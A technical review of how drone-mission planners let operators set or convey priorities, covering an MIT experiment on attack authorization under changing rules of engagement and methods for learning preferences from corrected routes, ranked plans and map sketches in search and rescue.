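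Suppose hostile destruction kept a weight of 0.05 when unselected, like everything else. With only area coverage selected, plan C would gain 0.05, reach 0.83 and beat plan A. The planner would then propose an attack the operator had not asked for, because the attack would reduce coverage only slightly. A small leftover weight is useful for the other quantities because, if two plans cover the same area, it makes the planner choose the one that also tracks more targets. It could also lead to an unwanted search, but that would only waste some fuel. Because an unwanted attack can kill people, the team set the unselected weight for hostile destruction to zero, to stop the planner from scheduling attacks without the operator's permission.

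Setting the reward for attacking to zero was therefore a safety decision, but it was weaker than a ban because the operator could restore the reward with one click. The planner did not record whether the current orders allowed attacks. The remaining safeguard was a window prompting the operator to approve each launch.

### Thirty operators and two missions

Clare and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups of ten. The fixed group used the original planner and could not change its priorities. The single-priority group could select one of the five quantities at a time, and the combined-priority group could select any number of them. After a tutorial, a 15-minute practice session and a short test, each person flew two 20-minute missions in random order. Each mission had ten moving targets, five of them hostile.

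In one mission, the orders to track all the targets found and destroy the hostile ones stayed the same. In the other, new rules of engagement arrived by text message every five minutes.

| Minute | Priorities | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets; tracking matters little | Forbidden |
| 5 | Search the south-east and south-west; then track known targets | Forbidden |
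| 10 | Track all targets closely; then save fuel; then destroy hostile targets | Allowed |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets | Required |

Neither group could fully enter these orders with its buttons. At minute 10 the commander ranked three aims. The single-priority group could enter only one of them, and the combined-priority group could enter all three but only as equals.

### What the operators gained

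The three groups did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. Most of the differences appeared in narrower measures. The figures below are group averages from the mission with changing orders, except the last row, which covers both missions.

| Measure | Fixed | Single priority | Combined priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found in the first five minutes | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
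| Targets found by the end | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets reclassified correctly | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Operators who attacked against orders | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Changes of priority per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |

Operators had to answer questions about the mission and update the map when a message identified an unknown target as friendly or hostile. These two tasks measured their situation awareness, meaning how well they knew what was going on. The combined-priority group scored highest on both. Clare and colleagues suggest that choosing the priorities kept operators involved with the mission's goals.

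This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each person answered only two questions in the mission with changing orders, so 95% versus 70% means 19 correct answers out of 20 versus 14. The statistical tests also treated each person's two missions as if they came from different people, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. On reclassification, both adjustable groups beat the fixed group but did not differ significantly from each other.

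The single-priority group's early lead is also hard to explain. Clare and colleagues think a single aim produced plans tightly focused on finding targets. But someone in the combined-priority group who selected only area coverage would have given the planner the same weights, so if the buttons caused the difference, they did so by changing what people chose. The single-priority group also didn't cover significantly more ground in those five minutes, even though the setting prioritized area coverage. By the end of the mission, its lead in targets found had almost disappeared.

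Clare counted about 36 statistical tests in the analysis. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about two would come out positive by chance. With a threshold strict enough to allow for this, the results on situation awareness and early targets are no longer significant. The difference in the number of changes remains significant, and so does the finding that the combined-priority group rated its own performance and confidence higher than the fixed group did.

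That group therefore felt more confident but did not achieve measurably more overall. The buttons also did not make the planner easy to understand. People in the three groups were about equally satisfied with its plans, and one member of the combined-priority group wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Just over half of all participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves.

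The experiment found no significant difference in overall performance, but with ten people per group it could have missed a real one. In the mission with constant orders, the fixed group found 72% of the targets, against 87% and 84% for the other two. A larger experiment might have confirmed a gap of that size. The fixed planner also used a different formula, so the comparison does not distinguish any benefit of the five quantities from any benefit of letting people choose among them. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have set better weights than the designers had. A fourth group, whose planner switched weights automatically whenever new orders arrived, would have helped to separate these effects.

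Of the 30 participants, 28 were students, and only one had any military experience. An earlier experiment on this simulator found that military experience made no difference to performance or workload. That gives some reason to think the searching and tracking results apply to military operators, but much less reason to think the results on obeying rules of engagement do, because armed forces train people to follow those rules.

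### The cost of stating a priority

The single-priority group changed its settings about once every 42 seconds, and the combined-priority group about once every 97 seconds. An operator who can select tracking and fuel efficiency together has no reason to keep switching between them. Four of the ten people in the single-priority group complained in writing about having only one choice.

Changing priorities did not make the operators significantly busier. Operators in every group were busy roughly 40% to 45% of the time. In the mission with changing orders, the fixed group took about 22 seconds to answer the first question, while the other two groups took about 9, which suggests that people with adjustable priorities had spare attention. Across the two adjustable groups, however, each additional change of priority was associated with an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in the share of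 time an operator was busy. The gap between these two groups was 16 changes, which would correspond to about 6 points. People who were busier for other reasons may also have changed their settings more, so the changes themselves may have added less than that.

Operators who spend less than half their time on the controls can reasonably accept this drawback in exchange for a planner that follows the latest orders. It would matter more to the drone crews in Schneider's study, whose missions turned into support for troops under fire.

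### New priorities and a standing ban on attacks

The order not to attack stayed in force for the first ten minutes of the changing mission, although the priorities changed after five. Three operators, all in the single-priority group, destroyed a hostile target during those ten minutes. The armed drone attacked only if hostile destruction was selected and the operator then approved the launch. The zero weight applied only while hostile destruction was unselected, so it could not have prevented these attacks.

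The fixed group had more opportunities to make the same mistake. Its members could not switch off hostile destruction, so their planner kept proposing attacks that the orders forbade. All ten cancelled at least one, nine cancelled two or more, and none let one go ahead. The other two groups combined made only one cancellation. The approval window evidently worked for people who had to keep refusing attacks, but it may have seemed like a formality to someone who had just told the planner to attack hostile targets.

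Operators could cancel an attack only with a button that also changed the target from hostile to unknown. Many never changed targets back to hostile after the orders began to allow attacks, so Clare left the fixed group out of the comparison of hostile targets destroyed in that mission. The button may also have lowered the group's score for reclassifying unknown targets, though the group had the lowest score in the other mission too, where the orders allowed attacks from the start.

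Clare and colleagues blame the violations mainly on how much interaction the single-priority buttons required, since each extra change was another chance to make an error. They say inexperience, too little training or poor design could also have been responsible. Checking whether the three violators made more changes than the other seven people in their group would test the first explanation directly.

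Chance could also explain this pattern. If the buttons made no difference and any three of the 30 participants were equally likely to break the rule, all three would be in the single-priority group about 3% of the time, and in the same group, whichever it was, about 9% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but three people are too few to establish that single-priority buttons cause violations.

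There is a case for a better design whatever those odds are. Operators are supposed to change priorities often, but a ban on attacks has to last until a commander lifts it. In OPS-USERS, the operator had to set both with the same buttons and remember the ban while changing everything else. The designers had already kept refuelling out of the scoring, and they could have done the same with the ban. Clare recommended letting operators mark a hostile target as ineligible for destruction. A lock on all attacks would also cover targets the vehicles had not yet found. Either would work like Schneider's hard constraints and remain in place however often the operator changed the weights.

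### Six people with their own tolerance for risk

Operators who can adjust the planner's weights may also pursue aims that nobody gave them. Laura Major Forest and three colleagues observed this in a study of mission planning for several drones. They presented the study in March 2007, according to the agenda of ASNE's *Human Systems Integration Symposium 2007* (2007), a naval engineering conference.

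Clare and colleagues describe how six people planned a mission in advance against known targets, each with a value and a risk. Some versions of the screen let them adjust the weights of five factors: target value, risk, the share of the available missiles used, distance and mission time. Their instructions encouraged them to maximize target value and minimize time.

The best plans on those two measures came from a version in which people could not change the weights. In discussions afterwards, participants said they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept. The planner could take risk into account, but the instructions did not require this, and the measure of success did not include risk. Someone who gave up a valuable target to keep a drone away from missiles would have scored worse, even if that was the plan they wanted.

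Whether the adjustable weights did harm depends on why the commander left out risk. If the commander assumed every pilot knows not to lose aircraft needlessly, the participants were filling in an obvious gap. But if the commander was willing to lose drones to save time, they were replacing the commander's priorities with their own. The weights can't show which was the case, because they record what the operator chose but not whether anyone had authorised it. If the planner showed how much target value or time each plan gave up to reduce risk, the commander could at least object.

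The participants gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control over the weights, and said they trusted its solutions more. But they had up to 15 minutes to make a plan, and each search by the software took 20 to 30 seconds. The study had only six participants, so it is better evidence that such a mismatch can occur than of how common it is.

Thomer (2007), one of Forest's co-authors, tested ways of helping people judge when to trust this kind of planner in the thesis *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms*. Participants planned routes for military aircraft attacking enemy targets. The redesigned controls and displays significantly affected their trust and, in some cases, the quality of their final plans. Participants still needed more information about how the software reached its solutions, much like the operators who felt they had to trick the OPS-USERS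 planner.

### Adjustable priorities since 2012

In *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012), who were part of the MIT team, report outdoor flight tests of the scheduling system with several vehicles. The tests included vehicle failures and an uncertain environment. Both matter when setting priorities, because the best plan on the screen may depend on a drone that is about to fail.

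Clare and colleagues proposed two improvements to the on-off buttons: rating each quantity as high, medium or low, or ranking them. Later researchers developed finer controls of both kinds. With Shaikh and Goodrich's adverb palette, an operator can ask for a route that is mostly stealthy and slightly quick. Operators could have used Schneider's ranked quality goals to express the orders at minute 10. Neither study tested whether these controls help people under time pressure follow a new priority without breaking an old rule.

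Finer controls also require the operator to know what each setting will do. Few people can say in advance how much coverage they will lose by having four vehicles save fuel, and the loss is even harder to predict with dozens of vehicles. *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions* (2020) addresses this problem with a model that predicts how the parameters of a swarm's mission affect one another. Operators can use its predictions to learn the trade-offs between objectives, decide how many vehicles to assign and notice when the swarm is not performing as it should.

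By 2026 some researchers were again trying to reduce how much the operator has to enter. The search-and-rescue platform of Prem Maben and colleagues treats a change in trade-offs, such as putting stability ahead of speed, as something for software to infer from the operator's actions. That would save the clicks that the OPS-USERS operators made, but it adds the risk that the software will infer the wrong priority. Software watching the three operators who attacked too early could have concluded that they wanted hostile targets destroyed. It would still have needed a separate record of the order forbidding those attacks.

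## Learning mission preferences from corrected and ranked plans

Operators who reset a planner's weights have to predict what the new weights will do to their vehicles. Most people find it easier to look at a finished plan and improve it, or to choose the better of two. In the 2010s, roboticists built planners that learn weights from such judgements, usually before a mission starts. (Later systems also learn from corrections made while the vehicle is moving.)

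In *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, Somers and Hollinger designed such a planner at Oregon State University for scientists who collect data with underwater vehicles. A scientist plotting a route near a harbour weighs the value of the measurements against the risk that a ship will hit the vehicle, but may find it hard to put a number on that balance.

### Learning from a small improvement

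In coactive learning, the planner proposes the route that scores best under its current weights. The scientist improves it slightly, for instance by moving one waypoint. The result only has to be better than the proposal, which is a much easier task than drawing the best possible route. The software then changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two routes:

new weights = old weights + λ × (features of improved route − features of proposed route)

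The learning rate, λ, determines how far one correction moves the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner starts with a weight of 10 for information and −10 for collision risk. The scientist moves a waypoint into a busy bay, which raises the information gathered from 0.50 to 0.70 and the risk from 0.30 to 0.60. With λ set to 10, the new weights are:

information = 10 + 10 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 12

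risk = −10 + 10 × (0.60 − 0.30) = −7

| Route | Information | Risk | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Improved | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

The planner now scores the scientist's version higher than the original route, and it will allow somewhat more risk on the next map too. If λ had been 1, the weights would have moved in the same direction, but the original route would still have scored higher. Some versions of the method therefore adjust λ so that each update fully corrects the latest mistake.

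The update is quick and simple, but it keeps only one set of weights, so the planner has no measure of how well the evidence supports each weight.

### Corrections that make a route worse

The basic method treats every change as an improvement, but Somers and Hollinger found that people often made a route worse without realising it. *Human–robot planning and learning for marine data collection* (2015), a longer account of their work, suggests that people look at the waypoints and neglect the legs between them. A scientist might move a waypoint to a safe spot and not notice that the vehicle now has to cross a shipping lane to reach it. The software would then infer that the scientist cares little about collisions.

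This problem grows as the planner improves. When a proposed route is nearly ideal, little is left to correct, so a larger share of the changes are mistakes, and the weights start to swing back and forth. Earlier researchers countered this by deliberately proposing imperfect routes half the time. Somers and Hollinger's simple planner produced imperfect routes without this step.

They also changed how the software uses its past estimates. It makes a histogram of the weights from all the updates so far, fits a bell curve to it and uses the centre as the new estimate, or uses the median if there are too few updates to fit a curve. Suppose five updates have put the risk weight at −7, −9, −10, −11 and −2, the last after a mistaken correction. The basic method would continue from −2, whereas the median is −9.

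To test this against known weights, the researchers combined maps of information and risk using weights of 30 and −10, and showed a person only the combined map. In each trial, the person improved 16 routes, each on a new map, by moving one point per route. Over 20 trials with each method, the histogram version accumulated error more slowly than the basic one, and it learned the preferences reliably in 10 to 15 updates. A bad correction could still worsen the basic method's estimate after many good ones.

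The combined map already balanced information against risk, so the person only had to find the valuable areas. The trials therefore show that the software can recover known weights from imperfect corrections, but not that scientists balance information and risk consistently on their own.

The histogram adapts slowly when a supervisor's priorities change, as does software that assumes a fixed goal. After 15 corrections under one priority, it would take at least 15 more under another to move the median most of the way to the new weights.

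### Trials on a lake

Somers and Hollinger then taught the planner to choose routes for an EcoMapper, a propeller-driven survey vehicle, in an inlet of Puddingstone Reservoir in California. Water depth and temperature replaced information and risk. For each of three preferences, a person also planned a route by hand, and the vehicle recorded depth and temperature along both routes.

| Preference taught | Ratio of learned weights, depth to temperature | Measured ratio, person's route | Measured ratio, planner's route |
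|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, cool water | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Depth of 6 m, temperature of 27 °C | 2.56 | 1.495 | 1.564 |
| Follow the 6 m depth contour | 9.81 | 1.205 | 1.078 |

The planner's routes had ratios close to those of the hand-drawn ones. In the last two trials, neither route came near the ratio of the learned weights. Somers and Hollinger attribute this to the lake, where deep water is usually colder, so a route can't vary the two quantities independently.

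The ratio is also a poor test of whether the planner had learned the contour preference. A standard back-and-forth survey pattern, planned without learning, had a depth-to-temperature ratio of 1.157, between the two values in the last row. The route is better evidence, since it closely follows the 6-metre line. There were few trials, and the researchers taught the planner their own preferences. They recommended testing it with a range of experts.

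The 2015 paper also describes software that suggests safer versions of a scientist's route. In simulations off southern California, using predicted currents and records of ship movements, it cut the risk of collision by up to 51% while moving the route less than 0.8 km. For that comparison, the researchers set the balance between safety and staying close to the original route by hand, so the result doesn't show how well the software can learn that balance.

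### What rankings and ratings contribute

Correcting a route still takes some skill. Somers's thesis, *Efficiently Learning Human Preferences for Robot Autonomy*, adds a second method in which operators rank or rate candidate plans. It represents the operator's preferences with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how much the operator values each possible balance of mission aims, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The model treats similar balances as having similar values, so one answer also provides information about plans the operator has not seen. The software uses the estimates and their uncertainty to choose the next question, focusing on finding the range of balances the operator likes best.

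A ranking shows which plans an operator prefers, but not how good the operator thinks they are. An operator who ranks A above B and B above C might consider all three excellent or all three unacceptable. A rating of 8 out of 10 for plan A shows how good the operator thinks it is, but it covers only one plan, and the operator may use the scale differently an hour later. The thesis combines rankings and ratings with a custom probit, a function that converts estimated values into the probability of an answer and allows for the different strengths of each kind of question.

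Software can also apply the noisy-choice model to a ranking by treating it as a series of choices, as Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, do. The person picks the best plan, then the best of the rest. If plans A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is:

P(A first) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.67

P(B before C) = exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.73

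P(A, B, C) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

A comparison of two plans has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information. Four plans have 24 possible orders, so ranking them can provide up to 4.6 bits, but the operator has to study all four.

Somers tested both methods in simulated lake-monitoring missions and concluded that they learned preferences efficiently and accurately. The later field trial tested only the coactive method.

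### Choosing which plans to compare

The number of questions matters even more with several vehicles, because their plans involve more quantities. In *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021) planned tours for a team of robots that had too little range to visit every area of interest. The operator identified the areas, but the software had to learn how much each was worth and how quickly repeat visits lost their value. For example, if each visit is worth half as much as the previous one, three visits are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 times the first.

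Their software keeps the set of tours the operator preferred last time and looks for another set to compare it with. Suppose the answers so far imply that the northern area is worth between one and five times as much as the southern one, and the current tours mostly visit the southern area. Those tours would be furthest from ideal if the true figure were five, so the software shows the operator the best tours for that case. If the operator still prefers the current tours, the software can rule out that extreme. Otherwise, the new tours replace the current ones. To allow for mistaken answers, the software repeats the search with some earlier answers reversed at random.

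Wilde and colleagues tested this on a map of 17 protected areas with two robots and simulated operators, who would pick the better of two randomly chosen plans 84% of the time. After two questions, the tours collected 82% of the reward of the best tours the planner could find with the true weights. After 20, they collected 95%, compared with 82% for a method that chose questions by how much information they were expected to provide and 68% for random questions. After 12 questions, the tours were as good as those planned for an operator who had entered the exact value of every area. With four robots and 20 randomly placed areas, the tours collected 89% after 20 questions. Real operators may be less consistent, particularly when comparing plans that differ in a dozen places.

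### Preferences that change with the situation

All these methods estimate one set of weights. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues argued in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019) that one set is often not enough, because people's preferences change in response to what others do. In their example, when a car cuts in sharply ahead of the user's autonomous car, the user first prefers to slow down and let it in. Frustrated by this, the user later prefers to block a car that tries the same thing.

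Suppose letting the other car in takes 4 seconds longer than blocking it and leaves 20 metres more room. A calm user values each extra metre at 0.5 points and each second saved at 1 point, so letting the car in is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points more than blocking it. An impatient user values each second saved at 3 points, which makes the difference 10 − 12 = −2 points. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the calm user lets the car in more than 99% of the time and the impatient user about 12% of the time.

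If a supervisor chooses each option once, software that assumes fixed weights would attribute the difference to noise. Its best fit would make the two options equal, for instance by valuing a second at 2.5 points, and so predict a 50% chance of either choice. That prediction is wrong for both moods, and asking more questions of the same kind would not correct it.

Basu and colleagues' method learns a separate set of weights for each mood, or mode, and how events move people between modes. Each question has several linked parts. The user first watches a short clip that sets the scene, then chooses between two ways it could continue. The chosen continuation leads to a second choice, so the software can learn how one event affects the next preference. With two modes, the model is:

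P(impatient next) = exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂))

Here u₁ and u₂ are scores for the impatient and calm modes, each a weighted sum of the features of the clip the user has just seen. If a sharp cut-in gives scores of 1 and 0, the probability of impatience is about 0.73. This improves on the constant 10% chance of switching in the earlier drone example because the chance now depends on what has just happened. The software never observes the mode, so it adds up the probability of the user's two answers over all four combinations of modes. It then selects the question expected to rule out the most remaining possibilities.

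In driving simulations with five features, such as speed and distance to other cars, the method learned both sets of weights, even when the simulated users gave noisy answers. Choosing questions actively sped up learning of one mode, and the method learned the more frequent mode faster. It was slow to learn what triggers a change of mode. Some runs used 2,000 questions, far more than anyone would answer before a drive.

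Ten people then took part in a user study. The researchers first used 50 questions to learn a general estimate as a starting point for each person's questions. Participants later rated drives planned with their own two sets of weights, with altered versions of those sets, and with a much more heavily altered set. They rated the drives planned with their own weights significantly higher.

However, the study found no significant dependence on mode. Each person's two sets of weights were nearly the same, and their average scores differed by only 6% to 12%. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for variation, and that a simulator may not make people angry enough to change their behaviour. The study also didn't compare the two sets with a single fixed set learned from the same person, so it can't show that two sets work better than one. The evidence that preferences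 change therefore comes from the simulations, in which the researchers had built the changes into the users.

If the method worked for drone crews, it could spare them from answering questions at the busiest moments. An operator could show before take-off how priorities should change if troops come under fire, and the software could apply the new weights when that happened. But someone would have to include the event in the practice questions, and the software would have no learned response to something unexpected, such as a radio message nobody had planned for.

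### The cost of asking

People need time to answer questions, and a system can need time to generate them. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want*, an early method from Dorsa Sadigh's group could take three minutes to generate the next question. Generating questions in batches was 15 to 50 times faster, although the system can't use the answer to one question to choose another in the same batch. The group also combined questions with demonstrations, and about 80% of people preferred the resulting behaviour to that of a robot trained on demonstrations alone. Some users still struggled with questions whose two options looked the same or seemed irrelevant.

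A scientist planning tomorrow's survey has time for 20 comparisons, but in the OPS-USERS experiment new orders arrived every five minutes. At 15 seconds each, 20 comparisons would fill that interval, whereas the operators could select a new priority with a click or two. Two well-chosen questions would take half a minute, which might be acceptable if Wilde and colleagues' early results held for real people. The communication link may also limit questions. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* describes a robot that learns which images interest its operator by asking over a link that can carry very little data.

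*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way to learn preferences from fewer, easier comparisons. The method targets comparisons at the features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and explains to the person what to look for. In simulation, targeting improved on standard question selection by up to 30.8% when questions were few. In a user study, targeting and explanations each significantly improved the estimate of what people wanted, and each made the other more effective.

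Informative questions tend to show people mediocre plans. A question is most informative when the software's current estimate scores all the options equally, so the options often don't improve even as the estimate does. Dennler and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm that samples plans near the ones the person has ranked highly, groups similar samples and shows one from each group, so the options are both better and easier to tell apart. They tested it with 100 simulated users who each ranked four options 30 times, and measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With four features, the standard information-based method did better, averaging 0.93 against the new algorithm's 0.88. With 32 features, the new algorithm averaged 0.52 against 0.37 and generated a question in about 5 milliseconds instead of 6 seconds.

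*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reduces the computation differently, by finding the few directions in which a large model's parameters moved during initial training and updating the parameters only along those directions after each answer.

Complicated preferences still take many questions to learn. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), reaching a 10% error rate in predicting preferences took 958 questions chosen at random, or 413 chosen by the best selection method. A plain weighted sum never reached that accuracy because the simulated preferences did not fit one.

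Dennler and colleagues also had people teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures, and the participants preferred the new algorithm. Teaching was the participants' only task, whereas an operator with four drones in the air would have to rank plans while watching camera feeds and answering the radio.

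## Inferring where a rescuer wants a drone to search

Rescue teams already plan on maps, so marking a map should distract a drone operator less than ranking a series of plans. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) describe RINAO (Responsive Interface for iNtuitive Aircraft Operation), an interface they developed at the University of Colorado Boulder. The operator marks places, sketches areas and picks out important features, and RINAO estimates from these how much each part of the map matters to that operator. A separate planner can then use the estimates to choose the drone's path.

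### The missing backpacker

Ray, a volunteer rescuer in Boulder County, Colorado, based the test scenario on that experience. In the scenario, a page wakes a rescuer at 6 a.m. on 11 October because a backpacker is overdue in the Indian Peaks Wilderness. At the command post, the rescuer learns that the missing man is 23 and may have been heading for Pawnee Peak. His recent ex-girlfriend reported him missing, and the breakup raises the possibility of suicide, so searchers should look more closely at the cliffs. His car has been on the east side of Brainard Lake since 9 October, an unusual starting point for that peak. Unexpected snow and high winds the day before may have made him shelter somewhere protected from the west.

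Searchers have found recent campsites in two valleys. Another team is assigned to the northern valley, and the rescuer's job is a "hasty search" of the southern one, a quick sweep along trails and other linear features.

A planner can't use most of this information directly, and Ray and colleagues think incidents differ too much for records of earlier searches to help much. A generative model could perhaps turn all the clues into a plan, but they argue that a competent operator would still have to check it. Their design therefore leaves the rescuer to interpret the clues, so the software only has to infer which places the rescuer currently considers important.

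### Points, phrases and priorities

RINAO divides the map into square cells, which were 100 metres across in the study. For each cell, it has the distance to the nearest road, trail, building, body of water, patch of trees and flow line (a stream, gully or other channel that carries water). The operator can add four kinds of input.

| Input | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Point to visit or avoid | A bend in a trail | Provides evidence about the weights of nearby features |
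| Priority | Trails | Starts that feature's weight at 6 instead of 0 |
| Sketched area with a phrase | "Go inside the southern valley" | Adds a new feature with a starting weight of 1.5 |
| No-fly area | An outline around the northern valley | Adds "Go outside" this area, with a starting weight of 6 |

A phrase combines "Go" or "Don't Go" with a compass direction or with "inside", "near" or "outside". For each cell, the software calculates the probability that the phrase describes it. A cell well inside the southern valley might get 0.99 for "inside", while one at the edge might get 0.5. These graded probabilities suit quick sketches because few people draw boundaries accurate to the nearest metre.

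Sketches also let the rescuer refer to features missing from the map data. RINAO has no data on cliffs, but the rescuer could outline one and add "Go near". The outline can have up to twenty corners and can bend inwards, as valleys and meadows often do.

### The value of one cell

The value of a cell is a weighted sum of its features, like the planners' objective functions in earlier sections. Each map feature counts most where it is closest:

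feature = exp(−distance / cell size)

A cell on a trail has a trail value of 1, a cell 100 metres away has 0.37, and one 300 metres away has 0.05. The operator can choose a different cell size, but this changes how far each feature's influence reaches. With 500-metre cells, a place 300 metres from the trail would have a value of 0.55.

Suppose, with invented weights, that the rescuer values trails at 2, flow lines at 1, roads at −2 and the inside of the southern valley at 0.5. One cell is 50 metres from a trail, 100 metres from a stream and 300 metres from a road, and has a probability of 0.9 of being inside the valley. Its value is:

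value = 2 × 0.61 + 1 × 0.37 − 2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1.94

A logistic function turns this value into the probability that, if the rescuer marks the cell, the mark will be "visit" and not "avoid":

P(visit) = exp(1.94) / (1 + exp(1.94)) ≈ 0.87

This is the noisy-choice model with two options, one of which has a value of zero. RINAO then allows for mistakes with an accuracy term of 0.9. It assumes that a mark means what it appears to mean nine times out of ten, and the opposite otherwise:

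P(visit mark) = 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.13 ≈ 0.80

### From the marks back to the weights

RINAO uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from the marks. Each weight starts with a bell-shaped prior. For map features, the curve is centred on 0 and very wide, because the rescuer hasn't yet shown whether they care about trails or lakes. The curves for phrases and priorities are narrower and centred on higher values, because the rescuer has already shown an interest in them.

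Combining the priors with the probabilities of all the marks gives a posterior, but no simple formula describes its shape. RINAO therefore uses the Laplace approximation. It searches for the most probable set of weights, measures how steeply the probability falls from that peak, and replaces the true curve with a bell curve of the same steepness. This is fast and shows how uncertain each weight is, but it describes only one peak, and contradictory marks can produce more than one.

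Suppose the rescuer marks three places to visit, all on trails and far from anything else. Ray and colleagues give the prior for map features as N(0, 10). If 10 is the variance, the trail weight rises from 0 to about 2.3, and its standard deviation falls from 3.2 to 1.8. The three marks show that trails matter to the rescuer, but leave a lot of doubt about how much.

The accuracy term limits the damage from a slip. Suppose the rescuer makes trails a priority, which gives the trail weight a prior of N(6, 3), and then accidentally marks one trail as a place to avoid. The weight falls only to about 5.9, compared with about 3.1 without the accuracy term. However, a deliberate mark has the same small effect, so a rescuer who no longer wants the drone to follow trails has to remove the priority.

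### Starting again after each change

When the operator presses "save", RINAO calculates the weights from the inputs on the map at that moment and does not carry over its previous estimate. Ray and colleagues chose this because a mission can change suddenly, for example when a ground team needs help searching a hard-to-reach area.

Starting again from 0 keeps RINAO from using evidence that no longer applies. Suppose the rescuer deletes the three "visit" marks on trails and replaces them with three "avoid" marks, because ground teams have now walked every trail. RINAO then estimates the trail weight at about −2.3. Software that kept the earlier marks as evidence would have three marks for trails and three against, and would infer that the rescuer doesn't care about trails. The fixed-goal model of the drone operator had the same weakness.

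RINAO responds quickly only if the operator keeps the map up to date. If the operator hears over the radio about a new campsite in the north but is too busy to update the map, the estimate will keep favouring the south. RINAO also gives an hour-old mark as much weight as a new one. A hidden Markov model might detect a change of aim from the operator's other actions, but RINAO relies on the operator to enter it.

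Starting again also discards what the software could learn about a person. One rescuer's "near" may mean 50 metres and another's 300, but RINAO makes the same assumption about both on every mission. Ray and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn such habits from repeated use. The software could still start each mission afresh if it stored the rescuer's meaning of "near" separately from the places they wanted to search last time.

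### A no-fly area that is only a weight

RINAO treats a no-fly area as a strong preference, which is risky because attractive features inside the area can outweigh it. Every cell outside the area gains about 6 points, and cells inside gain almost none. If trails are also a priority, a cell on a trail inside the area starts with 6 points, the same as an ordinary cell outside it. If flow lines are a priority too, a cell inside the area where a stream meets the trail starts with 12. Points on the map will change these weights, but they don't remove the risk.

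An area whose outline bends inwards may cause another problem. The software cuts it into simpler pieces, calculates the probability of the phrase for each piece and keeps the highest. This works for "inside", since a cell in any piece is inside the whole area. But in an L-shaped no-fly area, a cell in one arm is outside the other arm, so the published formula would give it a high probability of being outside the area. Unless the software handles "outside" separately, it would reward the drone for flying inside the no-fly area.

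In an example from the study, the path planned from the comparison method's weights followed a trail into a participant's keep-out zone, while the path planned from RINAO's weights stayed out. That is encouraging for RINAO, but it is only one example. A hard constraint like Schneider's would suit no-fly areas better, because the planner could delete the forbidden cells from the map before adding up values.

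### Testing whether the software and the rescuer agree

Researchers need a separate record of what the rescuer wants to check whether RINAO's weights match the rescuer's. People can't usually list their weights accurately, so Ray and colleagues used four tests that measure priorities in different ways. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed these tests to measure how well a person understands a robot's objective function. In their version, the robot's weights are the correct answer, but the RINAO study treated the person's answers as correct and scored the software against them.

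In the first test, the person writes down the features that matter and ranks them. The software produces its own ranked list. The score is the number of items the two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both, where an item is either a feature or a comparison between two features. In Ray and colleagues' example, the person lists trails and then streams, while the software lists trails, streams and woods.

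| Item | Person | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Trails | Yes | Yes |
| Streams | Yes | Yes |
| Woods | No | Yes |
| Trails above streams | Yes | Yes |
| Trails above woods | No | Yes |
| Streams above woods | No | Yes |

They share three of the six items, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5. The score does not distinguish between serious and minor differences. If the person had listed ridges, trails and streams, and the software had listed only trails and streams, they would also share three of six items and the score would again be 0.5. But the software would have missed the feature the person cared about most, whereas here it added one at the bottom.

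The second test works in the same way, except that the person chooses and ranks features from a list. In the third, the person draws the best path for the drone, and the software scores it with the inferred weights:

score = 1 − (value of planner's path − value of person's path) / value of planner's path

If the planner's path is worth 20 points and the person's is worth 9, the score is 0.45. In the fourth test, the person chooses between pairs of prepared paths, and the score is the share of choices that match the software's.

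Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, checked the four tests in an experiment with people and, by analysing which scores varied together, found two components. Feature alignment is how closely the person's features and weights match the machine's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour is. Policy alignment can be high even when feature alignment is low. If every trail on a map follows a stream, software that mistakes a preference for streams for a preference for trails will still plan good paths on that map, but not on one where trails and streams diverge.

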